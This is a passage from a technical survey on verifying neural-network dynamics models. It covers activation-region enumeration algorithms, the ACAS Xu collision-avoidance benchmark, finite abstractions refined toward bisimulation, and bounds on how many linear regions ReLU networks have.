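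From 110 110, crossing x₂ = x₁ leads to 110 010 and crossing x₁ = 0 leads to 010 110. From 110 010, crossing x₂ = 0 leads to 101 001. From 010 110, crossing x₂ = 0 leads to 001 001. All other crossings lead to patterns already on the list, so the search ends after five regions. The search can't miss a region, at least in exact arithmetic, because any two regions in a convex domain are connected by a path that crosses only faces.

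To continue, the program only has to keep the patterns it has seen in memory, at one bit per neuron. It can move the inequalities and the affine map of each finished region to disk. Vincent and Schwager report that networks with a few hundred neurons can have 100,000 to a million regions in the input set of interest. A million patterns for a 300-neuron network take up less than 40 megabytes. Programs that split all regions one layer at a time have to keep every polytope and its map in memory until the end, because a later neuron may still cut the polytope.

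The list of patterns can still become too long. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), which uses a similar search, warns that memory can grow exponentially with the number of neurons because the program stores every pattern it has checked. It addresses this by searching only a small bounded part of the input space, which is enough for many questions about a classifier's behaviour near a given input. This helps less with a finite abstraction, which needs cells for the whole domain.

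### Why one crossing can flip several neurons

Crossing a face can flip more neurons than the one whose inequality defines that face. In the example, crossing from 010 110 to 001 001 flips five of the six neurons.

This happens for two reasons. First, several neurons can switch on the same hyperplane. On the region 010 110, where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, the second and third neurons receive x₂ and −x₂, and the fourth and fifth both receive x₂, so all four inequalities describe the face x₂ = 0. Second, a neuron can switch at a boundary even if its own inequality defines no face of the region. The sixth neuron receives h₃, the output of the third neuron, which is zero throughout the region, so the sixth neuron's inequality is 0 ≤ 0. When the third neuron turns on across the boundary, h₃ becomes positive and the sixth neuron turns on too.

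Every other neuron keeps its setting. Its input is strictly positive or strictly negative in the interior of the shared face, and because the network is continuous, the input keeps that sign a short distance beyond the face. In the example, the first neuron, which receives x₁, keeps its setting.

RPM therefore goes through the layers in order and rechecks only the neurons whose inequality either coincides with the face or reduces to 0 ≤ 0. For each of them, it recomputes the input as an affine function of x, using the settings already updated in earlier layers. It then chooses the setting that makes the neuron's inequality hold on the far side of the face. For example, when RPM crosses x₂ = 0 from the region with pattern 010 110, the second neuron turns off and the third turns on, so the first layer outputs (0, 0, −x₂). The fourth neuron receives x₂, which is now negative, and turns off.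 The fifth receives zero and turns off, and the sixth receives −x₂ and turns on, which gives the new pattern 001 001.

The first version of the algorithm, in a conference paper by Vincent and Schwager, flips all of these neurons except those whose new input is identically zero, which it sets to off. This simpler rule fails for a neuron that receives h₂ + h₃, which equals |x₂| in the example. That input is zero on the face and positive on both sides, so the neuron must stay on, but the rule turns it off. The later rule handles this case correctly.

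*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) rules out these complications by assuming that the weights are in general position, which excludes only a set of weights with probability zero. Each face then belongs to exactly one neuron, and their program flips only that neuron. Vincent and Schwager, however, found inequalities of the form 0 ≤ 0 to be common in practice. Also, to predict several steps ahead, RPM can chain copies of a dynamics model into one deeper network. Because the copies share their weights, the deeper network is not a random choice among networks of its size, so the probability-zero argument does not automatically cover it.

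### The collision-avoidance test

Vincent and Schwager compared RPM with three other exact methods on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue collision-avoidance advisories to unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs (distance, angles and speeds) and five outputs, one per advisory. They tested the requirement that a network never advise "Clear of Conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

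RPM checks whether a region leads to a forbidden output in the same way as a verifier checks for an edge between two cells. The running times in seconds on a single core were:

| Network | Result | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1,7 | Unsafe | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N1,8 | Unsafe | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N3,8 | Safe | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
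| N5,6 | Safe | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

The face lattice method goes through the network layer by layer and was the fastest exact method for computing reachable sets before RPM. The solvers Reluplex and Marabou search for a violation without listing all the regions.

On the unsafe networks, RPM was several hundred times faster than the face lattice method because it can stop at the first region that contains a violation. A layer-by-layer method has no finished region to test until it reaches the last layer, and by then it has done the splitting for every region. RPM's advantage depends on where its search starts. It probably found a violation within the first few regions, since it took only 0.01 seconds. If the unsafe inputs had filled only a small part of the input space far from the starting point, RPM might have taken nearly as long as on a safe network.

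RPM took about twice as long as the other method to prove a network safe, which requires both methods to cover the whole input set. Vincent and Schwager do not explain the gap, but repeated work is a likely cause. RPM computes and prunes the inequalities of all 300 neurons again for every region. A layer-by-layer method cuts along a first-layer neuron once, and every region later formed from the resulting pieces keeps that cut. RPM still proved safety faster than Reluplex and Marabou.

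A layer-by-layer program could also stop early if it took one piece of the first layer through all the remaining layers before starting on the next piece. Robinson and colleagues' algorithm would allow this order, since it splits each region independently. The program would then produce finished regions from the start, need less memory, and still share the work on early layers.

The running times on safe networks are more relevant to a finite abstraction, because its graph must include every cell in the domain before it can be used to prove anything. Stopping early only helps to find an unsafe move quickly.

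### Vertices and merged regions

*Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (Masden, 2022) builds the regions from their corners. In an n-dimensional input space, a corner is a point where the switching surfaces of n neurons meet. For the first layer, the program solves a system of n linear equations for every choice of n neurons. For each later layer, it takes each region found so far and intersects the new neurons' hyperplanes with each other and with the region's faces. It keeps an intersection point only if all the earlier neurons have the same sign there as in the region, which shows that the point belongs to the region.

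For every corner, the program records whether each neuron's input is positive, negative or zero. With weights in general position, exactly n entries are zero, and replacing each zero by plus or minus gives the patterns of the 2^n regions that meet at that corner. Masden proves that the corners and their signs determine how all the regions, faces and edges fit together. The on/off patterns of the regions alone don't determine this, because two networks can have the same set of patterns but differently connected regions.

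Corners are useful for an abstraction because the image of a bounded cell is the smallest convex set containing the images of its corners. The disadvantage is that the running time, though polynomial in the number of neurons, is exponential in the number of inputs. Masden tested networks with at most four inputs, and the largest four-input network had two hidden layers of eight neurons each.

*A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (2024) computes linear regions instead of activation regions. It writes a piecewise affine function as the difference of two functions, each a maximum of affine functions. It then intersects the pieces of the two functions, groups the intersections on which the difference is the same affine map, and separates each group into its connected parts. The output is a list of unions of polyhedra, so a verifier that requires convex cells has to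 split the unions again.

### The largest complete lists

Gaines and Bi search from each region to its neighbours, as RPM does, and build a graph whose edges connect regions that share a face. This graph is not the finite abstraction, because one step of the model can lead to a region far away.

With n inputs and weights in general position, a region provably has at most 2n faces on average, however wide or deep the network is. In a network with five inputs and hundreds of neurons, for example, a region has at most ten neighbours on average. This limits the number of crossings that a search like RPM has to process. It does not reduce the number of linear programs by as much, because the search still has to determine which neurons form those faces.

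Gaines and Bi's largest complete lists of regions come from networks with five inputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained to classify synthetic data. These networks have about 5 million regions on average, compared with about 620,000 for networks with the same layers but four inputs. They also trained a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons on California house prices, and analysed two layers of 64 neurons in an image classifier, which receive ten inputs from the layers before them. They could not list all the regions in either case and stopped both searches after 8 million.

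The running time depends on more than the number of regions. RPM took 44 hours to list the 93,298 regions of the combined network for Vincent and Schwager's taxiing aeroplane. The state has only two dimensions, but the network handles camera images.

A user also cannot reliably tell beforehand whether a run will finish. Vincent and Schwager know of no method that estimates the number of regions accurately without listing them. Stargalla and colleagues prove that for networks with two or more hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of regions even to within an exponential factor, unless widely believed assumptions of complexity theory are false.

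### Regions lost to rounding

All of these algorithms are exact in theory, but most linear programming solvers round numbers, so the algorithms can miss very thin regions. An abstraction built from an incomplete list may be unsound.

Gaines and Bi's search probably missed a region in a few runs. A network with five inputs and a single hidden layer of 16 neurons in general position always has 6,885 regions, but their average over repeated runs is 6,884.87. Their program seems to have missed regions even though it slightly relaxes the inequality it is testing to reduce such errors.

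A neighbour search can tolerate some errors because it overlooks a region only if it misses every face through which it could enter that region. Gaines and Bi prove that if the first layer has at least n neurons, every region has at least n neighbours, although some neighbours of a region at the edge of a bounded domain may lie outside the domain. In layer-by-layer splitting, a single wrong answer makes the program leave a region whole when a neuron should have cut it. The program then uses a slightly wrong affine map on the sliver beyond the missing cut.

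Masden's algorithm does not have to test whether a neuron's input at a corner is exactly zero, which rounding makes difficult. It finds each corner by setting n inputs to zero, so it is already clear which inputs are zero there. The other inputs are positive or negative, and a small rounding error does not change their sign unless the region is about as small as the error. With a neighbour search or layer-by-layer splitting, a verifier can avoid rounding by solving the linear programs in exact fractions, but this takes longer.

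## Transitions between cells, and why affine cells still need refining

Affine cells make every edge of the graph exact, but the graph can still contain spurious paths, so the verifier usually has to split the cells further.

### Images, preimages and edges

Let P be the cell Gx ≤ g, on which f(x) = Ax + b. Its image f(P) is another polytope. If A is invertible, substituting x = A⁻¹(y − b) into the inequalities of P gives those of the image:

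GA⁻¹(y − b) ≤ g.

In the six-neuron example, region 110 110 is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). Its map (−x₁, x₂/2) sends it to the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 2) and (−4, 2). If A is singular, as in region 010 110, the image has a lower dimension than the cell, and A has no inverse to substitute. The verifier then has to eliminate x from y = Ax + b and Gx ≤ g, which can take much longer. Vincent and Schwager do this with a projection method called block elimination.

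Preimages are easier. Let Q be the cell Hy ≤ h. The states of P that enter Q in one step are

{x in P : Ax + b in Q}, or Gx ≤ g and HAx ≤ h − Hb.

To describe the set of points in P that map into Q, the verifier only has to rewrite the inequalities of Q in terms of x and append them to those of P. This works for singular maps too. A linear program then tests for an edge from P to Q by checking whether the set is empty, so the verifier can build the whole graph without computing an image.

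Edges to the node "out" need a different test, because the outside of the domain is not convex. For each face c·y ≤ d of the domain, the verifier maximises c·(Ax + b) over P, and the edge exists if any maximum exceeds d. A box-shaped domain in n dimensions has 2n faces, so this takes at most 2n linear programs per cell.

The edges also stay exact if the verifier allows for a bounded prediction error. Suppose the next state is Ax + b + w, where w can be any vector in a polytope W. The edge test is still one linear program, with w as an additional unknown. Yordanov and Belta treat this case as a PWA system with an uncertain b. If the matrix A is also uncertain, the image of a cell can be nonconvex. They replace such an image with its convex hull, which brings back relaxation error.

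### Testing fewer pairs

Vincent and Schwager's van der Pol model has 248 regions, so testing every ordered pair for a transition, including each region with itself, requires 61,504 linear programs. Their model of a taxiing aeroplane has 93,298 regions, which gives about 8.7 billion pairs. At one millisecond per program, the tests would take about a minute for the van der Pol model and about 100 days for the aeroplane model.

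Most pairs are too far apart to need their own linear program. The verifier can enclose each image in a box by minimising and maximising every coordinate of Ax + b over P, which takes 2n linear programs per cell, or about 373,000 in total for the aeroplane. It then runs the exact test only on cells whose boxes overlap the image's box.

Another shortcut uses the fact that f(P) is convex. The verifier picks a state in P whose next state lies in the domain and runs the network on that next state. The activation pattern identifies a first successor of P without solving a linear program. The verifier then tests the neighbours of this cell, then the neighbours of every cell that passes, and stops when none are left. It can't miss a successor, because the closed cells that a convex set meets are connected through shared faces.

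A neighbour search has already found which cells share a face, so the verifier can trace the cells an image meets by moving from neighbour to neighbour. In two dimensions, a cell has at most about four neighbours on average. If each image in the aeroplane model met ten cells, the verifier would need roughly 50 tests per cell, or fewer than 5 million in total. The same method works for preimages only if they are connected, which is guaranteed when the model has a continuous inverse.

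When the goal is only to find what is reachable from a given set of initial states, a verifier can avoid more work by computing a cell's edges when the graph search first reaches that cell. It then doesn't test edges from cells the search never reaches.

### Exact edges, impossible path

None of this removes aggregation error. Consider the one-dimensional model

f(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5)

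on the interval [0, 1]. It is the two-neuron network from earlier with slopes of 1.5 and −1.5 instead of 2 and −2, so f(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.5 and f(x) = 1.5(1 − x) beyond. The graph of f is a tent that rises from 0 to 0.75 and falls back to 0. The two cells are L = [0, 0.5] and R = [0.5, 1]. Let the point 0.5 belong to L alone, which avoids the extra edges of closed cells.

L maps onto the interval from 0 to 0.75, and R maps onto the same interval without the endpoint 0.75. Both images overlap L and R, so the graph has all four edges, and some state makes each of these transitions. The graph therefore allows every sequence of L and R, including L, R, L, L.

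No trajectory follows that path. A state that comes from L is at most 0.75, so the state in R is between 0.5 and 0.75. The next state is at least 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. If it lies in L, it is between 0.375 and 0.5, and the state after that is between 0.5625 and 0.75, which is in R.

When the cells are affine, the verifier can check a whole path with one linear program, since every later state is an affine function of the first. Here the conditions on x are

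x ≤ 0.5, 1.5x > 0.5, 1.5(1 − 1.5x) ≤ 0.5 and 2.25(1 − 1.5x) ≤ 0.5.

The last of these requires x ≥ 14/27, or about 0.519, which contradicts the first.

A trajectory can follow each shorter part of the path, going from L to R to L or from R to L to L (as 0.9, 0.15, 0.225 does). But the states in R that are followed by two visits to L are at least 7/9 (about 0.778), while states reached from L are at most 0.75.

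### Splitting by preimages

To separate these states, the verifier can divide each cell according to which cell comes next. In L, the next state is in L if 1.5x ≤ 0.5, so the cut falls at 1/3. In R, the next state is in L if 1.5(1 − x) ≤ 0.5, so the cut falls at 2/3. This gives four cells, each named here after its own letter and the letter of the next visit:

- LL = [0, 1/3]
- LR = (1/3, 1/2]
- RR = (1/2, 2/3)
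- RL = [2/3, 1]

This round does not remove the path. The image of LR runs from 1/2 to 3/4, so it overlaps RL. The image of RL runs from 0 to 1/2 and covers LL, which has an edge to itself. The sequence LR, RL, LL, LL is therefore a path in the new graph, and it visits L, R, L, L.

A second round divides the four cells according to which of the four comes next, and gives eight:

| Cell | Name | Image | Successors |
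|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2/9] | LLL | [0, 1/3] | LLL, LLR |
| (2/9, 1/3] | LLR | (1/3, 1/2] | LRR, LRL |
| (1/3, 4/9) | LRR | (1/2, 2/3) | RRL, RRR |
| [4/9, 1/2] | LRL | [2/3, 3/4] | RLR |
| (1/2, 5/9] | RRL | [2/3, 3/4) | RLR |
| (5/9, 2/3) | RRR | (1/2, 2/3) | RRL, RRR |
| [2/3, 7/9) | RLR | (1/3, 1/2] | LRR, LRL |
| [7/9, 1] | RLL | [0, 1/3] | LLL, LLR |

A path that visits L, R and L in turn now has to start in LRL. The only successor of LRL is RLR, which leads to LRR or LRL. Both of those lead to R, so the path L, R, L, L is no longer possible.

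If the cells were closed instead of half-open, the path would remain after the second round. Since f(7/9) is exactly 1/3, the image of RLR would meet LLR at 1/3, which would add an edge from RLR to LLR.

*Finite-State Simulations and Bisimulations for Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (Mirzazad-Barijough and Lee, 2011) defines refined cells in general by the sequence of regions that a trajectory visits. After k rounds, two states are in the same cell if their trajectories are in the same region at each time from 0 to k. Each edge of a graph corresponds to a sequence one region longer than those that define the graph's cells, so each edge corresponds to one cell of the next partition. In the example, the graph of two cells has four edges, and the graph of four cells has eight. The table lists 14 edges for the graph of eight cells, so a third round gives 14 cells.

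If a round leaves the partition unchanged, every cell has a single successor and the partition is a bisimulation. That never happens in this example. The state 0.5 × (2/3)^k reaches 0.5 after exactly k steps, because each step multiplies it by 1.5. Round k therefore makes a new cut at that state, so no finite bisimulation keeps L and R apart.

### Splitting only where the answer is open

Dividing every cell in every round creates many cells that do not affect the property being verified. Yordanov and Belta's algorithm divides cells more selectively. The user states the property in linear temporal logic, which can express statements such as "the trajectory eventually enters region 3" or "it visits region 5 again and again". The algorithm looks for the initial states from which all trajectories satisfy the property.

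In each round, the algorithm searches the current graph for cells from which every path has the property and cells from which every path violates it. It doesn't split these cells further, because doing so can't change the answer. From each of the other cells, some paths have the property and some don't, so the algorithm splits these cells to try to separate the two kinds of path.

Suppose such a cell P has k successors. The algorithm computes the preimage of each successor within P. If the model is deterministic, every state has exactly one next state, so the preimages divide P into at most k non-overlapping pieces. Each piece has an edge only to the successor it maps into, so its outgoing edges need no further tests. The algorithm still has to retest the incoming edges from P's predecessors and, if P had an edge to itself, test the edges between the pieces.

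With uncertainty there can be more pieces, because a state can have several possible next states. With a disturbance between 0 and 0.1 added to the tent map, states of L up to 4/15 always move to L, those above 1/3 always move to R, and those in between can move to either. L then has three pieces for its two successors, and splitting the middle piece further can't give its states a single successor. In general, k successors can give up to 2^k pieces, one for each combination of successors. Ten successors can give about a thousand pieces, compared with at most ten for a deterministic model. The pieces can also be nonconvex.

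The splitting is not guaranteed to end, so the algorithm does not split a cell if the largest ball that fits inside it has a radius below a chosen limit. Every initial state that the algorithm certifies has the property, but some cells may remain undecided, so the algorithm may fail to certify other states that also have it.

Yordanov and Belta tested the algorithm on their two gene-network models. The toggle switch has two genes that suppress each other, two state variables and nine rectangular regions. Finding the initial protein concentrations that lead to each of its two stable states took less than 20 seconds, or up to 10 minutes with uncertain parameters. The repressilator has three genes, three state variables and 27 regions, and its protein concentrations oscillate. Finding the initial states from which the first protein keeps returning to high concentrations took less than 20 minutes.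 They conclude that the method is unsuitable for systems with many dimensions or problems that need many rounds.

Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues (2013), in *Formal analysis of piecewise affine systems through formula-guided refinement*, reported how many cells such runs produce. They compared the 2010 algorithm with a faster one on the same two networks:

| Property | Regions | Cells, 2010 method | Cells, 2013 method | Time, 2010 method | Time, 2013 method |
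|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle switch reaches region 3 | 9 | 463 | 423 | 97 s | 29 s |
| Toggle switch reaches region 7 | 9 | 459 | 419 | 96 s | 28.9 s |
| Repressilator keeps oscillating | 27 | 2,970 | 2,845 | 153 min | 17 min |

The times for the 2010 method are longer than in the original paper, presumably because these runs allowed up to 20 rounds of refinement. The new method settled the property for 99.8% of the toggle switch's state space and 99.6% of the repressilator's.

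Both models are affine in each region, so there was no relaxation error to remove. The number of cells still grew by a factor of 47 for the toggle switch and 105 for the repressilator because of aggregation error. The factors may be smaller for a ReLU model, whose initial regions are usually smaller.

The newer method runs three to nine times as fast with nearly the same number of cells. Much of the speedup comes from its search, which replaces each group of nodes in the search graph with a single dummy node as soon as it has settled that group. By the end of each toggle-switch run, the search graph had shrunk to 7 nodes. The older method searches two graphs, one for the property and one for its negation, and for the first property these had 926 and 463 nodes.

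Yordanov and colleagues also prove that the partition does not have to be a bisimulation to give an exact answer. For a deterministic model, it is enough that within each cell either all states have the property or none do. The tent map shows how large the difference can be. Start again from L and R, and cut L at 1/3 and R at 7/9:

- [0, 1/3] leads to itself and to (1/3, 1/2].
- (1/3, 1/2] leads only to (1/2, 7/9).
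- (1/2, 7/9) leads to itself and to (1/3, 1/2].
- [7/9, 1] leads only to [0, 1/3].

These four cells are enough to exclude the path L, R, L, L, whereas excluding it took eight cells when every cell was split. With these four cells, we can also show that a trajectory starting between 1/3 and 7/9 never falls to 1/3 or below. So a small graph can answer an infinite-horizon question about a model that has no finite bisimulation. The difficulty is finding the right cuts, which were easy to choose here because we already knew the answer.

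In a stability example from Mirzazad-Barijough and Lee's paper, selective splitting works well without such hindsight. The system has five regions, and the first graph is enough to decide stability for all but one. Splitting that region by its successors gives five pieces, one of which is undecided, and splitting that piece gives the same result. If the verifier splits only the undecided cell each time, the number of cells grows from 5 to 9 to 13, after which only a thin tube of states remains undecided.

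### When refinement is certain to end

No refinement method can find a finite bisimulation for every PWA system. Pola and Di Benedetto (2012), in *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, point out that reachability is undecidable for these systems, so no algorithm can determine, for every system and every pair of sets, whether a trajectory leads from one set to the other. If a method always found a finite bisimulation, we could use it to determine this.

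Guarantees exist for systems whose trajectories all move inwards. In *Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems*, Aydin Gol, Ding and colleagues (2012) studied systems that apply one of several matrices at each step. Each matrix is stable, meaning that applying it repeatedly makes any state converge to the origin. They also assume a polyhedral Lyapunov function V that works for all the matrices. V measures how far a state is from the origin, and the states where V is at most a given value form a polytope. Every step multiplies V by at most a fixed factor ρ < 1.

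The algorithm treats a small polytope around the origin as a single target cell and ignores the dynamics inside it. It divides the space between this polytope and a larger one into nested slices, with V growing by a factor of 1/ρ from one slice to the next, so each step of the dynamics moves a state at least one slice inwards. The algorithm works outwards from the target, splitting each slice by the preimages of the cells closer to the origin. Those cells are already final when it reaches a slice, so it never has to revisit one and it ends after the last. The result is a bisimulation of the dynamics up to the moment a trajectory enters the target.

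The theorem guarantees a finite number of cells, but that number can be large. Aydin Gol and colleagues' example has two state variables, two matrices, three polytopes of interest and ρ = 0.94. Eleven slices cover the space between V = 5.063 and V = 10, so every trajectory reaches the target within 11 steps. The bisimulation has 9,677 cells and took two hours to compute. Verifying a property then took two minutes. Ding, Lazar and Belta (2012) had earlier proved the result for a single stable matrix in *Formal Abstraction of Linear Systems via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions*. Such a system has only one affine piece, so the splitting comes from the polytopes of interest and the slices.

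The proof requires V to shrink at every step but does not require the system to be linear, so it should also apply to a ReLU model with a stable fixed point if we can find a polyhedral V that shrinks by a fixed factor in every region. Such a V may be hard to find for a model with thousands of regions, and it may not exist on the whole domain.

Mirzazad-Barijough and Lee prove termination for another class of systems, in which trajectories drift in one direction. They consider a bounded set that no trajectory leaves, and they require two things:

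- Whenever a state changes region, it moves at least a distance γ.
- Every move makes progress along one fixed direction, by at least a fraction ε of its length.

If the set has width w in that direction, a trajectory can change region at most w/(εγ) times. A finite bisimulation exists under a further condition on how long trajectories can stay in a region before settling there. In the four-region example, the theorem's upper bound is 20 rounds of refinement, but two are enough.

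The conveyor belt that moves items forward by 0.4 metres per step drifts in the same way. If we split its one-metre cells into 0.2-metre cells, each one moves exactly onto the cell two places ahead, which removes the false two-step path from the first metre to the third.

Without such a guarantee, a verifier can still bound the error. Pola and Di Benedetto follow each round of preimage splitting with extra cuts that reduce the diameter of every cell by a fixed factor. They bound the distance between the model and the abstraction by the largest cell diameter, so the error tends to zero as the rounds continue. But halving the diameter of a box in n dimensions means cutting it into 2^n pieces, or 64 for a six-dimensional state. The extra cuts also don't depend on the dynamics, so the procedure may miss a finite bisimulation that exists.

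### How the cells multiply with the time horizon

Refining every cell k times gives the activation regions of the network that chains k + 1 copies of the model f. An activation pattern of this network lists the model's patterns at times 0 to k, so two states are in the same refined cell exactly when their trajectories visit the same regions of the model at those times. The composition of k + 1 copies of f is affine on each refined cell.

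The tent map f has 2 pieces, and applying it two, three and four times gives 4, 8 and 14 pieces. The next six counts are 24, 38, 60, 92, 142 and 216. The count doubles at first because the fold at 0.5 cuts the image of every piece in two. From the fourth step on, some images miss the fold. For instance, three steps map the cell [4/9, 1/2] to [9/16, 3/4], which lies entirely to the right of 0.5, so the fourth step does not split it. Two of the eight pieces stay whole at this step and the other six each split in two, so the total is 14 instead of 16.

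In the long run, the growth depends on how strongly the map stretches. Bu, Zhang and Luo (2020), in *Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks via Topological Entropy*, use topological entropy, which for a map of an interval with finitely many rising and falling pieces is the exponential rate at which the number of pieces grows under repeated application. For a tent map with slopes a and −a, where a is between 1 and 2, the entropy is log₂ a, so the number of pieces grows roughly like a^k. In the example a is 1.5, and the step from 142 to 216 pieces is already a factor of 1.52. *On Entropy and Monotonicity for Real Cubic Maps* gives the general rule that if the slope of a piecewise linear map of an interval has the same absolute value everywhere, and that value is at least 1, then it is the growth factor.

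In any dimension, stretching increases the minimum number of cells. The k-step map is affine within each cell, so the part of a straight line segment in that cell is still straight after k steps. If it stays in the domain, it can't be longer than the domain's diameter. So if a segment across the domain becomes a folded curve 1,000 times as long as the diameter, the original segment must cross at least 1,000 cells.

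By contrast, if the slopes of the tent are 0.8 and −0.8, both cells map into the interval [0, 0.4], which is part of L, so the two original cells are already a bisimulation. The k-step map has two pieces for every k.

The growth rate does not determine how much refinement a particular property needs, though. With slopes of 2 and −2, the number of pieces doubles at every step, the maximum for a map with two pieces. Yet each cell's image covers the whole interval, apart from at most an endpoint, so a trajectory exists for every finite sequence of L and R. The two-cell graph therefore has no false paths, and a verifier that only checks which sequences are possible does not need to refine it.

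Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Local large deviations for linear-region growth in random piecewise-linear networks*, examine whether this doubling persists when the weights have small errors. They compose tent maps whose slopes vary randomly around 2 and −2 from one step to the next. A piece can then miss the fold and fail to split, as in the example. But they prove that for any growth factor below 2, the number of pieces eventually exceeds what that factor would give, provided the variation is small enough. Exponential growth therefore does not require exact weights, at least near this extreme case.

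They also prove an upper limit that applies in higher dimensions. The number of convex pieces needed for m + k steps is at most the number needed for m steps multiplied by the number needed for k steps, so a model with N regions can have at most N^k over k steps. The actual number can be far lower. For Vincent and Schwager's van der Pol model, the limit for ten steps is 248^10, or almost 10^24, while the ten-step network has 33,946 regions.

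## How the number of regions grows with network size

A verifier that uses activation regions as cells has to handle every region in the domain before it refines any. The number of conceivable activation patterns is a poor estimate of the number of regions. Vincent and Schwager's van der Pol model has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and only 248 of the 2^40 conceivable patterns occur.

Some published results give the maximum number of regions that any choice of weights can produce for a given number of inputs, layers and neurons. Others give the expected number when the weights are random, as they are before training. Verification requires the count for one particular trained network. Neither kind of result provides that count, but the expected number is much closer to it than the maximum is.

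### One hidden layer

Each neuron in a single hidden layer switches along one hyperplane of the n-dimensional state space. Let R(N, n) be the largest number of regions that N hyperplanes can make, and suppose we add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last hyperplane is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the N − 1 earlier ones cut it into at most R(N − 1, n − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so

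R(N, n) = R(N − 1, n) + R(N − 1, n − 1).

For example, two crossing lines divide the plane into four regions. A third line meets them at two points, which cut it into three pieces, so it adds three regions and makes seven. Starting from R(0, n) = R(N, 0) = 1, the recurrence gives

R(N, n) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n),

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the N neurons.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) credits this formula to Zaslavsky and adds that hyperplanes reach the maximum exactly when they are in general position. In the plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Random weights satisfy this condition with probability one. So for one hidden layer, the expected count over the whole space equals the maximum, and training can lower it only by moving the hyperplanes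 out of general position. A bounded domain can contain fewer regions, because some hyperplanes may miss it or cross each other outside it.

If N is at most n, the sum equals 2^N and every pattern occurs. If N is much larger than n, the last term dominates and the sum is roughly N^n/n!, so the state dimension is the exponent:

| Neurons in one layer | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 6 dimensions |
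|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 | 1,351 | 6,196 | 60,460 |
| 40 | 821 | 10,701 | 102,091 | 4.6 million |
| 100 | 5,051 | 166,751 | 4.1 million | 1.27 billion |

A network of 100 neurons is small, and a six-dimensional state describes only the position and velocity of one object in space. Doubling the layer to 200 neurons multiplies the number of regions by about 4 in two dimensions and by about 67 in six, to 85 billion. If the verifier works in the joint space of states and inputs, each control input adds a dimension and so raises the exponent by one.

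### The maximum for deeper networks

The same argument gives an upper bound for deeper networks. Within one region of the first layer, every second-layer neuron switches along a single hyperplane, so the second layer can cut the region into at most R(N₂, n) pieces. The same holds for every later layer. With N₁, …, N_L neurons in the layers, the number of regions is at most

R(N₁, n) × R(N₂, n) × … × R(N_L, n).

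For two layers of 20 neurons in the plane, this is 211² = 44,521.

Montúfar and colleagues show that some weights come fairly close to this bound. Their construction folds the state space. With p neurons, a layer can compute the zigzag

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) − …,

which rises from 0 to 1 on the interval [0, 1], falls back to 0 on [1, 2], and continues like this for p intervals. It maps each interval onto [0, 1]. In the plane, a layer of 20 neurons can use ten of them for each coordinate, so it maps each of 10 × 10 = 100 squares onto the same unit square. If the second layer then cuts the unit square into 211 regions, those cuts appear in all 100 squares, and the network has at least 21,100 regions. In general, if every layer has at least n neurons, Montúfar and colleagues prove that the maximum is at least

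⌊N₁/n⌋^n × … × ⌊N_{L−1}/n⌋^n × R(N_L, n),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 40 neurons and two inputs, these bounds show how strongly the maximum depends on the number of layers:

| Arrangement | Maximum is at least | Maximum is at most |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 40 | 821 | 821 |
| Two layers of 20 | 21,100 | 44,521 |
| Four layers of 10 | 875,000 | 9,834,496 |

The state dimension n matters even more with several layers, because it is the exponent in every layer's factor. For L layers of equal width and a fixed n, the maximum number of regions grows like the width to the power nL. In six dimensions, the maximum for two layers of 20 units each is between 44 million and 3.7 billion.

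Stargalla and colleagues list several later papers with better bounds, including a 2018 paper by Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam. Its upper bound accounts for the bottleneck effect. If only k first-layer neurons are on in a region and k is less than n, the second layer can cut that region into at most R(N₂, k) pieces.

With two layers of eight neurons and a six-dimensional state, the first layer makes at most R(8, 6) = 247 regions, so the product bound is 247² = 61,009. Only one first-layer pattern has all eight neurons on, eight have seven on, and 28 have six on. The other 210 regions must have five or fewer neurons on, even if we choose the patterns to make the bound as large as possible. The second layer can cut those regions into fewer pieces, and accounting for this lowers the bound to 39,057. For two layers of 20 neurons and a two-dimensional state, the refinement doesn't change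 the bound, because the 211 first-layer regions could all have at least 18 neurons on.

A network needs carefully coordinated weights to approach the maximum number of regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) illustrates this with a network by Telgarsky that computes a sawtooth with 2^k teeth using only 3k + 4 neurons. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases removed most of the teeth. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change in the weights never destroys a region, because every region has positive volume. Random weights therefore have some chance of producing a very large number of regions, though Montúfar and colleagues concede that this chance may be very small.

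### The expected count at random weights

In a second paper, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove an upper bound on the average count. They make four assumptions about the random weights and biases:

- The weights have a joint probability density, and the network does not reuse the same weight in several places.
- Given all the weights and the other biases, any group of biases also has a density.
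- The input to each neuron, as a function of the state, is not too steep on average. Formally, the m-th moment of the size of its gradient is at most C^m for every m, with the same constant C at every state.
- The biases are not bunched together. Given everything else, the joint density of any k biases is at most B^k for some constant B.

Under these assumptions, there is a constant T, depending only on C and B, such that the expected number of activation regions in any sufficiently large cube is at most

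(volume of the cube) × (TN)^n / n!,

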